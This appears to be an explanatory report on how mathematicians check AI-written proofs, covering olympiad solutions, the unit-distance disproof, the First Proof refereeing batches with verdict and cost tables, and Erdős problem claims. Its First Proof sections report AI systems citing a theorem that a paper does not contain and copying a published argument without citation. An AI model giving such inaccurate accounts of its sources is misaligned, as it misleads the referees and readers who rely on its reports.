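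Two attempts relied on a false lemma about the Lefschetz number, which mathematicians use to detect points that a transformation leaves in place. Weinberger's counterexample was the number line with every point shifted by the same amount. No point stays in place, yet the Lefschetz number, as the attempts defined it, is −1. A reader can test a suspicious lemma on a very simple case like this before working through its proof.

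Nelson looked for the flaw in the attempt at his question by searching for the first statement about V that was stronger than what is generally true. This is faster than reading from the beginning, but the reader has to know what is generally true. Tamara Kolda searched for the source of the main idea in an AI solution that was correct and in one respect better than her own. She found it in an earlier paper that the model hadn't cited.

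The level of detail is another guide. In the attempt at Srivastava's question, three pages of standard facts were followed by an assertion, without details, that a technique called the residue calculus would complete the proof. It therefore makes sense to find the step on which the proof depends and read that first, rather than give the longest passages the most attention.

Sun recommends that the reader write out each step in more detail without changing the argument. A step that can't be expanded this way may hide a gap. Every outside theorem needs a proof or a precise source, and the reader has to check that its conditions hold. This would have exposed Aletheia's rule about the Euler characteristic, because no source would have supported it for infinite spaces.

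The method is slow, and it can make a reader too strict. When Sun had an AI agent apply it to 21 proofs, the agent rejected all ten flawed ones but did not approve three of the eleven valid ones. One of those three was another of Aletheia's answers to Weinberger's question. It relied on a property that specialists assume for groups of this kind without stating it, and the agent treated the unstated assumption as a gap.

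## Correct proofs that take an unusual route

Mathematicians can react badly to a correct argument because it leaves something out, as Aletheia's did, or because it takes a route they didn't expect. They may call it wrong, accept it only after a long struggle, or check it quickly and think little of it. The complaint that mathematicians dislike AI proofs could refer to any of these reactions, and the evidence for each is different.

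### Surprising steps in olympiad solutions

Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO is to prove that two angles add up to 180° in a diagram built from a triangle ABC and the point I where its angle bisectors meet. According to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025), a human contestant would typically use trigonometry, complex numbers or other computations. AlphaGeometry 2 added a single point, E, where the perpendicular from A meets the line BI. Since AEB is a right angle, E lies on the circle with diameter AB. The center of this circle is L, the midpoint of AB, which is already in the problem, so LE = LB. The angles LEB and LBE are then equal, and LBE equals EBC because BI bisects the angle at B. So LE is parallel to BC and passes through the midpoint of AC, which is also in the problem. These steps take about a minute to check, even for someone who would never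 have thought of adding E. The system found its solution within 30 seconds, and Joseph Myers gave it full marks.

AlphaGeometry 2's developers report that their geometry experts saw "superhuman creativity" in many of its solutions. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) makes this look less mysterious. It describes a solver that picks extra points by simple rules, trying midpoints, reflections, intersections and feet of perpendiculars. The extra point E is the foot of a perpendicular. Unusual solutions can also be roundabout. For a problem from 2008, AlphaGeometry 2 added 13 points, while the system in *GenesisGeo* (2025) added two and found a new proof that an IMO gold medallist confirmed.

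Problem 6 of 2024, which AlphaProof solved, depends on finding a strange function. In the wording that IMO (2024) published, a function f from fractions to fractions is "aquaesulian" if, for every x and y,

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

The task is to find the smallest c such that, for any such function, f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values. The obvious example, f(x) = x, gives only the value 0, which makes c = 1 a tempting guess. But suppose f keeps the whole-number part of x and reverses the sign of the rest. If x = m + a and y = n + b, where m and n are whole and a and b are at least 0 and less than 1, then f(x) = m − a and f(y) = n − b, so

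x + f(y) = (m + n) + (a − b) and f(x) + y = (m + n) + (b − a).

When a is at least b, applying f to the first expression gives the second. When a is smaller, applying f to the second gives the first, so one of the two conditions always holds. The sum f(r) + f(−r) is 0 for every integer r, but f(½) + f(−½) = −½ − 1½ = −2. The sum therefore takes at least two values, so c is at least 2. A separate argument shows that c is exactly 2.

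The blog post *Anatomy of an FE* (2024) remarks that the fractional part seems to come "out of thin air" unless one has already made progress on the upper bound. Timothy Gowers, who marked the solutions with Myers, told Google DeepMind that he was very impressed the program could find such a "non-obvious construction". The function is hard to think of but takes only a few lines to verify.

### A route the experts had ruled out

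Research proofs are harder to check, and an expert may have reasons to think a particular method can't work. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. Its fifth problem concerns an equation for a quantity like the temperature along a rod. Heat spreads, random noise disturbs every point at every moment, and an extra push acts only where the temperature is exactly zero. The question was whether the equation can have more than one steady state, meaning a probability distribution over temperature profiles that doesn't change with time.

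Jonathan Mattingly and two colleagues had worked for four to five weeks to prove that there can't. In a statement written before the test, Mattingly listed classical methods that one might hope to use, including one based on Girsanov's theorem, which compares a random process with and without a push. He explained that the push in this problem was too irregular for those methods. The human proof instead uses a weaker property of the process's long-run behavior.

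ProofCouncil, a system that a team from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University built mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, used Girsanov's theorem after all. It proved a lemma that controls the accumulated effect of the push by splitting time into carefully chosen pieces. With that estimate, the theorem shows that any event with probability zero for the equation without the push also has probability zero, at any later time, for the equation with it. This result is somewhat stronger than the corresponding one in the human proof, and uniqueness follows from it by a classical argument.

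All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless, although they wanted some notation defined and the role of the first lemma explained. A hasty expert could have dismissed it on seeing Girsanov's name. The same referees rejected ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the problem. That answer claimed a comparison of this kind from every starting point, but the result it cited gives one only from almost every starting point. Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would have trouble locating this gap, but the referees could evidently distinguish it from a new route.

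### The unit-distance disproof

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a square grid, some distances occur often. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65, and shrinking the grid turns that distance into 1. Using larger numbers that are sums of two squares in more than one way, Erdős obtained slightly more than n pairs. He conjectured that for any fixed ε > 0, the count stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large. The OpenAI model found point sets that exceed this bound for some fixed ε.

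Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, present a simplified version of the argument. It starts by treating the grid points as complex numbers a + bi. In this number system 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and the quotient

(2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5

has length exactly 1. Other primes that split in this way give further numbers of length 1, and Erdős's construction amounts to using more and more primes.

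The new proof fixes the primes and enlarges the number system. In a larger system there are f essentially different ways to place the numbers in the plane, much as √2 can stand for either root of x² = 2. A single prime, such as 101, can then split into f pairs of factors. Choosing a power from 0 to k for each pair gives (k + 1)^f combinations, and these yield at least

(k + 1)^f / h

numbers that have length 1 in all f placements. Here h is the class number, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails. The danger is that h grows fast enough to cancel the gain. The model avoided this with an infinite tower of number systems, of a kind known from work by Golod and Shafarevich, in which h is at most C^f for some fixed C. Choosing k much larger than C leaves plenty of numbers of length 1.

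The points are the numbers with a fixed denominator that lie in a bounded region in every placement. Adding a number of length 1 moves a point by exactly one unit. There are at most A^f points and at least B^f unit distances, where B is greater than A and neither depends on f. So n points have at least n^(log B / log A) unit distances, and this exponent is fixed and greater than 1. In the simplified proof it exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but that is enough to refute the conjecture. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) records that Will Sawin soon found a construction with exponent 1.014114. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a formal proof of the disproof in 14,831 lines of Lean, which assumes two older theorems.

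Several of the nine mathematicians explained why people had missed this. Sawin showed that fixing a larger number system and extending the point set in the usual way gives Erdős's old bound again, so there is no sign that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from systems of bounded size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but called it "a very scary dynamic". Gowers had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture.

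None of these mathematicians doubted the proof because of its unexpected route. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI had asked to check it, wrote that it "did not take long" to convince himself it was correct, and found the argument clever and natural. Arul Shankar considered it a very "human" proof. Tsimerman would have accepted it for any journal, and Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, though he said he lacked the background to assess it in detail. The mathematicians did find some steps odd, and simplified them. The model built its tower from extensions whose degrees are powers of 3, although powers of 2 are simpler, and it used many primes where Sawin saw that one was enough.

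Melanie Matchett Wood objected that the model's paper didn't properly cite closely related earlier work. Thomas Bloom thought the result had taught mathematicians something about the problem, but expected some to be disappointed that it introduced no new geometric tools.

Gowers suggested a way to understand why such a surprising proof was quick to check. He would measure a proof's difficulty as roughly 2ᵏ + t, where k is the length in bits of the shortest hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, and t is the time the reconstruction takes. Here the hints are to look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and let the number systems grow while keeping the primes bounded. Nobody had followed these hints before, but an expert who has them can reconstruct much of the proof.

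The model produced the proof in one go, and people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, before readers saw it. Victor Wang noted that checking went fairly smoothly because a complete argument takes only a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one.

### Euclid proved again

These cases don't show whether AI proofs regularly take different routes from human ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* by having three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. Each proof could cite only Euclid's basic assumptions, definitions and earlier propositions. The researchers compared each proof's citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation using the Jaccard similarity, the number of citations two proofs share divided by the number that appear in either. If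 Heath cites four results and the model cites six, with three in common, the similarity is 3/7, or about 0.43.

Three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 had an average similarity of 0.68 with one another and 0.37 with Heath's text. Runs of the same model are likely to resemble each other, but the researchers found the same overall pattern when they added Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. About 40 per cent of Opus's citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13 per cent of Heath's. Because Heath's text was the only human baseline, the study can't show how much two human authors would differ.

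Low similarity to Heath's proof can mean that the model took a different route, or only that it spelled out steps Heath omitted. To tell these cases apart, an AI judge applied a fixed sequence of tests. It failed any proof that cited a later proposition and recorded a perfect match if the citations were identical to Heath's. Otherwise, it checked for missing cases, unsupported claims, circular reasoning and invalid inferences. It had to presume the proof valid unless it could document a defect. It then compared the proof's main intermediate conclusions with Heath's. If they were the same, the proofs differed only in level of detail. If they differed and the reasoning was complete, the model had taken a different route. There was also a check for contradictions in the geometry.

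After the models redid their faulty proofs, about 68 per cent of Opus's proofs differed from Heath's only in detail and 27 per cent took a different route. In Proposition 5.18, for example, Heath argues by contradiction from three earlier theorems, while Opus worked directly from the definition of proportion. GPT-6 Astra took a different route for 161 propositions and Fable 5.1 for only 34, so the models were more alike in citing basics than in finding new arguments.

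The judge and the geometry check flagged 29 of Opus's 1,395 proofs as wrong. Two of the paper's authors reviewed them and overturned three verdicts, all on Propositions 9.9 and 9.10. As the models received it, Proposition 9.9 says that if a sequence such as 1, 4, 16, 64 grows by a constant factor and its second term is a square, then every term is a square. The reason is short: if the factor is b², the terms are 1, b², (b²)², (b³)² and so on. Heath's proof goes on to treat cubes. The judge had Heath's proof beside the model's and counted the absence of cubes as a missing case, although the statement asked only about squares. (Editions of Euclid usually include a second sentence about cubes in both propositions, so the data set may have cut it off.)

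Three wrong verdicts out of 29 is a substantial share, but three is a very small number compared with all the proofs judged. The review gives less evidence about false acceptances, because the two authors checked only 18 of the 371 proofs that the judge finally classed as taking a different route, and the paper describes no check of the much larger group that differed only in detail.

### The overbar in Chapter 6

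In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results in a single volume. Sienicki and Sienicki's project collected reviews of them, and one objection in it turned out to be a false rejection of a lemma. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, explain what happened. Chapter 6 deals with quantum games played n times in parallel, and one of its lemmas contains the condition

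(1/(n − |D|)) · Σ P(W̅ᵢ | W_D) > δ,

where the sum runs over the rounds i outside a set D. Wᵢ means that the players win round i, the bar over the W turns this into losing it, and W_D means that they win every round in D. The condition says that, for players who have won every round in D, the average chance of losing one of the others is greater than δ.

Arguments of this type usually enlarge D one round at a time. If the average chance of losing exceeds δ, at least one round's chance does too. Adding that round to D multiplies the probability of winning everything in D by less than 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1, the probability falls below 10 per cent after 22 steps.

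An early audit used text that software had extracted from the PDF. The software had dropped the bar, so the condition required the average chance of *winning* to be greater than δ. Players who always win satisfy this, yet adding rounds to D never reduces their probability of winning them all. The auditors therefore reported what looked like a reversed sign. Their reasoning was plausible for the altered formula and could have supported a counterexample to it, but that formula was not the one in OpenAI's manuscript. They withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page, and their revised audit records no confirmed defect in the argument they examined.

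Tao's warning about silly errors in AI proofs may make an objection like this easier to believe, because a reversed sign is the kind of error a reader would watch for. Chapter 6 also had only one report of its own, so it had no second reviewer to notice the missing bar.

### Strange proofs and opaque proofs

No human expert in these cases rejected a valid proof because its route was strange. The AI judge treated Heath's text as the standard, and the auditors read a damaged formula. The experts who read the unit-distance disproof and ProofCouncil's solution accepted both. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because valid proofs that are wrongly dismissed usually go unnoticed. The unit-distance proof also had the attention of leading specialists, and First Proof had recruited referees to read every submission.

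First Proof's editors also told referees to give a correct and comprehensible solution no worse than "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations. The referees' comments therefore include criticisms that the verdicts don't reflect. ChatGPT's solution to the sixth problem counted as essentially flawless, but one referee described it as the human strategy with "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". On the seventh problem, referees agreed that one correct solution was too badly written to publish, but it still received "minor revisions". A journal could have rejected it, and a count of rejections would then have grouped it with wrong proofs.

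ChatGPT's solution to the sixth problem took a familiar route and won little admiration, while ProofCouncil's took a new one and impressed its readers. The referees disliked arguments that were hard to follow, and a conventional argument can be as hard to follow as an unusual one. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede make a related objection to the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They argue that a proof should contain ideas that people can grasp and share, so that in principle anyone can check it without trusting someone else. Their objection would still apply if the proof's 17 million lines followed a method that every number theorist already knew.

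A proof that is hard to follow can still meet with something close to rejection when checking is slow. Referees of another solution to the sixth problem found no mathematical faults, but one said its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". They finished because they had agreed to read it. If a proof like that came from an unknown source, there might be no one willing to start checking it, and it would go unused without anyone having called it wrong.

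## Refereeing AI proofs without knowing their source

The referees who worked through that solution knew that an AI system had written it, but not which one. They were judging the second batch of First Proof, a challenge that began in February 2026 with ten unpublished questions. Mathematics referees usually see the author's name, and a company that announces a proof chooses which proof to show. For this batch, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and hid the systems' names from the referees.

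### The open week in February

Mohammed Abouzaid started First Proof because AI companies' demonstrations "did not really reflect my experience as a mathematician", he told the Harvard Gazette in *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026). He thought the companies favoured results they could measure automatically. Mathematicians sometimes receive about $5,000 for each test problem they write for AI, according to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), and Abouzaid had turned down an invitation to write some because he wanted a public, independent test.

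The eleven organisers chose lemmas (smaller theorems they had proved on the way to larger ones) whose proofs were about five pages or less. They posted the questions on 5 February and kept the answers encrypted for about a week, so no model could find them online. Anyone could try the questions with any system. Nobody marked the results, but mathematicians discussed them on a message board.

According to Moskowitz in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much people had guided the AI. OpenAI's staff, for example, had suggested strategies to their model, and the company later withdrew one of its six claimed solutions. The score also depends on which attempts are counted. Moskowitz credits the AI systems collectively with at least six of the ten problems, while The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted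 models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that only two proofs held up when the organisers tried public models. Abouzaid and colleagues had warned from the start that the questions were not yet a benchmark.

### Choosing problems that AI had failed to solve

For the second batch, the organisers asked mathematicians for unpublished problems that needed an unusual idea and had proofs of at most eight pages. Contributors described in advance what was new in their argument and how hard it had been to find. They also agreed not to work for AI companies between March and September. An expert suggested by the contributor checked each human proof.

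Gilbert, a contributor, recalls in *First Proof, Second Proof* that the contributors had about 20 candidate problems. In late April they tried them on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, through a service that did not let the companies keep the questions. Each attempt could last 30 minutes. The organisers dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a reference that quickly led to the answer. None of the models solved any of the final ten.

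A system's score on these ten problems therefore probably understates how often it would solve an ordinary lemma of similar length. The filter was also imperfect. Gilbert notes that the models used for it did not search the web, and the organisers could not include ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because it was unavailable on the same privacy terms. That model later solved half of the problems that had passed the filter.

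### Four systems, 39 solutions and 30 referees

The organisers ran four systems between 28 May and 1 June. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt for each problem. The others were harnesses, programs that call existing models many times and use them to check or improve one another's output. ProofCouncil and the UCLA Moonshot Harness, whose team included Terence Tao, relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had 24 hours to answer all ten problems on a computer the organisers controlled, with no further human input. Errors from OpenAI's servers prevented ProofCouncil from answering Problem 6, so the four systems produced 39 solutions.

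The organisers gave the solutions animal names, such as Ocelot, Badger and Marmot. They recruited three referees for each problem, using lists the contributors had suggested, and the 30 referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. Two or three referees read each solution, depending on how intricate the editors thought it was. Referees could ask one another to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own verdicts. Abouzaid and colleagues defined the verdicts as follows.

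| Verdict | Definition |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | "all disagreements are stylistic" |
| Minor revisions | "a few errors which can be readily corrected" |
| Major revisions | "a flaw in the implementation of the strategy which requires significant work to address" |
| Reject | "follows a strategy which is not clearly salvageable" |

A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions, so the boundary between minor and major revisions mattered most. When referees asked about it, the editors told them to imagine that a specialist had repaired the gap. The revisions were minor if the referee was confident enough to accept the repair without seeing it, and major otherwise. The editorial board then read the reports and settled on one verdict for each solution.

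### Results and costs

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed.

| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | minor | reject | reject | reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 5. Random heat equation | flawless | reject | reject | reject |
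| 6. Lattice theory | no answer | flawless | flawless | reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | flawless | minor | flawless | minor |
| 8. Matroids | reject | major | reject | reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | major | reject | major | reject |
| **Passed** | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** |
| **Cost** | **$3,186** | **$4,799** | **$117** | **$1,014** |

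Seven problems had at least one passing solution, but no single system passed all seven. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave ProofCouncil "six or seven" and ChatGPT four to five, and attributed these ranges to the unclear pass mark. A simpler explanation is that ProofCouncil had no answer to Problem 6. Abouzaid and colleagues thought it would plausibly have solved the problem, since ChatGPT did. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports the score on the nine problems that both systems answered, which was six for ProofCouncil and four for ChatGPT.

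The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model it was built on, at about 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil's lead over ChatGPT came from Problems 3 and 5. If ProofCouncil's harness made no difference, each of these problems was equally likely to favour either system, and both would favour ProofCouncil one time in four. On its own, the lead is therefore weak evidence that the harness helped, but the novel solution of Problem 5 strengthens it. Timeouts or similar faults may have hurt Momus's result, since its team found signs that they had corrupted at least four calls.

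The time people had needed to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. Problem 6 had taken its two contributors four to five months, and ChatGPT produced an essentially flawless solution for $11. Larry Guth estimated that Problem 4 had taken him about two weeks at a third of his working time, but no system made substantial progress on it, and ProofCouncil alone spent $951 on it. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said that the unsolved problems tended to be further from published work in their subject or proof ideas.

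### Missing steps and missing names

The referees often found that a solution explained routine steps in meticulous detail but gave too little detail for the hardest one. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 8 was readable until the crucial step, where it gave a vague paragraph about standard arguments. A referee wrote that its solution to Problem 4 "trivially deduces the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated". ChatGPT had cited one of Guth's earlier papers for a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem.

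Momus's attempt at Problem 4 was much easier to dismiss. Its first page contained two inequalities about a pair of four-dimensional boxes. Doubling the edge lengths of both boxes multiplies the left side of each inequality by 2⁴ and the right side by 2⁵, so neither can hold for boxes of every size.

Problem 2 was a variant of a question that Richard Schwartz had already answered. He had proved that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band that doesn't pass through itself. His new version replaced the smooth paper with flat triangles that can stretch and shrink. Schwartz wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. All three passing solutions followed his published argument for the lower bound. ProofCouncil copied parts of that argument line by line, including the labels B, T, D and H, without citing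 the paper. It also found a six-triangle construction that surprised the referees.

Abouzaid and colleagues write that such copying would probably get a human submission rejected immediately. The solutions passed because referees could not give correct mathematics a verdict below minor revisions. Referees flagged missing or wrong citations in more than half of the 39 solutions, so a "pass" often meant that the proof was correct but unfit to publish.

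The answers also varied in how much they explained. UCLA's answer to Problem 7 repeatedly used the word "admissible" without defining it, while its answer to Problem 9 justified even the equation (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1.

### Where referees hesitated

The editors' summaries describe no solution that one referee would have passed and another rejected. Most disagreements were between neighbouring verdicts. One referee found ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 1 essentially flawless, while another wanted minor revisions because of its wording, and the editors chose minor revisions.

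The line between major revisions and rejection was less clear. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8 relied on a "fact" that was not in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, but found only some ideas. The editors rejected the solution. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 10 also relied on a central technical result that it hadn't proved, and one referee rated it between major revisions and rejection. It received major revisions because the rest of the strategy seemed coherent. Neither solution passed, so the difference did not affect the main result.

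Problem 3 did test the pass mark. In it, each weight in a collection that adds up to 1 is kept with probability p, independently of the others. The problem is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, the kept ones total at least p with probability at least p.

If there are three weights of 1/3 and p = 0.4, at least two have to be kept. The chance of this is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352,

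which is less than 0.4, so p = 0.4 fails. If p = 1/k for a whole number k, the property always holds. To see this, give each weight one of k colours at random. At least one colour must have a total of 1/k or more. Since the colours are interchangeable, any particular colour reaches this total with probability at least 1/k. The weights of that colour are a random selection in which each weight appears with probability 1/k, as the problem requires.

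Nobody knows the full answer. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, had proved that the property holds for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it with a well-known conjecture. ProofCouncil missed that connection and didn't prove this result, but it proved the property for p = 1/k and, apparently for the first time, for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. All three referees recommended minor revisions to its solution. Momus's solution was rejected because it proved only the case p = 1/k and wrongly conjectured that no other value works except 0.

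The four verdicts were defined in terms of errors, but here the referees had to decide how complete an answer had to be. Their choice was sensible because even the contributors had only a partial answer. A referee who insisted on the contributors' own result could have failed ProofCouncil, which would have reduced the number of solved problems from seven to six.

### What the animal names could hide

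A referee who didn't see names couldn't easily favour a particular company or model. This was a clear improvement on the 2025 Olympiad arrangement in which OpenAI chose its own markers.

But all 39 solutions came from AI systems, and the referees knew this. One referee described ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 7 as "the closest facsimile to one that might be written by an actual mathematician". The experiment therefore can't show whether the referees would have treated the same proof differently if they had thought a person wrote it.

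A system's style could also reveal which system it was. Nikhil Srivastava, another organiser, told Moskowitz that referees noticed an unusual "texture" in some answers, with many citations for routine steps and less detail where the argument was hardest. In Momus's answer to Problem 7, a referee singled out the phrase "structurally mandates", and referees of its answer to Problem 9 noted odd uses of "exactly" and "strictly". Some of its outputs contained disclaimers inserted by the harness. A referee who used Gemini every day might have guessed where these came from. The other three systems were harder to tell apart because they shared a base model. Each referee also saw solutions to only one problem, and so had little chance to learn a system's habits. Nothing in the editors' summaries suggests that a guess changed a verdict.

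The editors knew which system had written each solution, chose the number of referees, and made the final decision. They had limited room for favouritism because their decisions stayed close to the referees' recommendations, and they published the reports. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has since used those reports to test AI checkers.

### The third batch

The organisers let the public try a few more problems in an informal summer experiment, then ran a third batch in October. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes ten new problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so missing citations and mathematical errors no longer came under a single verdict.

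First Proof (2026) also introduced negative scores to encourage systems to leave a problem blank rather than submit a wrong proof. If a correct answer earned 1 point, a blank 0 and a wrong answer −1, a system should answer only when it is more than 50 per cent sure. This rewards systems that can detect their own failed proofs, which would save referees a lot of reading.

Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports how many problems each system passed, with a pass defined as an average correctness score of at least 0.5.

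| System | Main model or models | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, with others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Every problem was solved by at least one system. The better score again cost much more, with ProofCouncil at $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra at $36. MerLean passed fewer problems than Astra did alone, which suggests that a harness can make a good model's answers worse. Siege, Anthropic's harness, passed three problems and left some of the other seven blank, so it submitted fewer than seven wrong proofs. Humanize used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and all its solutions contained major errors.

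Citations had improved but were still poor. Reviewers found them adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition.

First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. The published verdicts give ProofCouncil six passes, so the claim is right for ProofCouncil only if one also credits it with the missing Problem 6. *From Solvers to Research* warns against combining the two batches into one success rate, since both the problems and the scoring changed. The new models are probably better, but the scores can't show by how much.

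### How far the scores can be generalised

The organisers of the second batch chose short, self-contained problems that other models had failed to solve, and most contributors worked in the United States, so the batch was far from a random sample of research lemmas. Even with a random sample, a score of six out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate from about 26 to 88 per cent. Thirty people can referee solutions of at most 12 pages in two days, but they couldn't do the same for proofs of several hundred pages.

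The organisers tested only systems that the public could use or whose code they could release. This excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in June, and Moskowitz reports that the organisers turned down offers to test internal models. The scores therefore show what the systems available to mathematicians can do, provided they can pay for them, but not what the companies' best systems could do.

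Letting contributors suggest referees is a reasonable way to find specialists, but contributors may suggest people who share their view of how a problem should be solved. One referee for Problem 2 complained that UCLA's solution cited other papers but that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not". The missing paper was Schwartz's, so the referee was evidently Schwartz himself, who was unusually well qualified to spot the borrowing but was also judging systems on a problem he had contributed. For Problem 5, however, the referees accepted a method that the problem's contributors had thought unusable.

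Publishing the problems and reports also changes what later scores mean. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that another harness solved nine of the third-batch problems. The grading compared the harness's claimed results with the contributors' statements and the referees' summaries. That comparison doesn't check the proofs, so this score is weaker evidence than ProofCouncil's, which came from experts who had read its proofs.

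Those experts could also compare each solution with a human proof that another specialist had already checked. Momus's answers to Problems 1 and 8 were attempted proofs of false statements, and a referee who knows the right answer can reject such a proof before finding the faulty step.

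## Checking claims to have solved open problems

The First Proof organisers took their questions from people who already knew the answers and hadn't published them. Nobody has done that preparation for a public list of open problems, so when an AI system claims to have solved one, someone has to check whether the list states the intended question, whether the argument is right and whether a solution was already in print, and judge how hard the problem was. Much of the experience with these checks comes from the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He posed more than a thousand, often with a cash prize.

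### Bloom's list and Tao's wiki

Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting Erdős's problems for his own use in early 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. He put them on a website and chose the most sensible version of any question Erdős had left unclear. In August 2025 he added a comment section, where professionals and amateurs began to check one another's arguments. That November Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company, posted some progress he had made without AI. Terence Tao replied that he had found a flaw, but agreed after a rapid exchange that the argument worked.

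Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, of which 652 were open. Roughly, "open" here means only that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

Tao started a public wiki that tracks what AI has contributed to these problems. Scientific American reported that between October 2025 and February 2026, AI tools helped get about 100 of them marked as solved, mostly by finding old solutions. *From Solvers to Research* calls the wiki an "observational register". People choose which problems to try and which results to report, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it.

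### Ten solutions that were already in print

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed that Problem 339 on Bloom's site looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He then worked with Mark Sellke, who was at OpenAI while on leave from his academic post. Scientific American reports that they found overlooked solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

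This was useful work, but some OpenAI staff described it badly. Kevin Weil, a vice-president at the company, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that the model had found papers he hadn't known about, and that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. Weil deleted the post. "Finding a solution" can mean proving a result or locating someone else's proof, and readers would naturally have assumed the first.

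### Aletheia's 700 attempts

Google DeepMind soon gave a much fuller account of its own attempts in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). Between 2 and 9 December 2025, the team ran the research agent Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia's built-in AI checker flagged 212 of the answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these down to 27 serious candidates. Specialists then examined the candidates and consulted outside experts when they couldn't tell whether a correct solution was new.

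The team reached a clear verdict on 200 of the 212 answers. The other 12 were ambiguous, some because the question was open-ended.

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but only for a misread or faulty statement | 50 |
| Correct for the intended question, solution already known | 9 |
| Correct for the intended question, apparently new | 4 |

Of the 63 answers with a correct argument, only 13 addressed the intended question. Two of the four new answers settled only one part of a multi-part problem. The count of new answers was once nine, and it fell each time because the team or its readers learned more about the literature, never because of a mathematical error. *From Solvers to Research* gives five new answers and eight known ones, apparently from an earlier version of the paper. DeepMind would have gained from higher numbers, which makes its account of the failures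 more credible.

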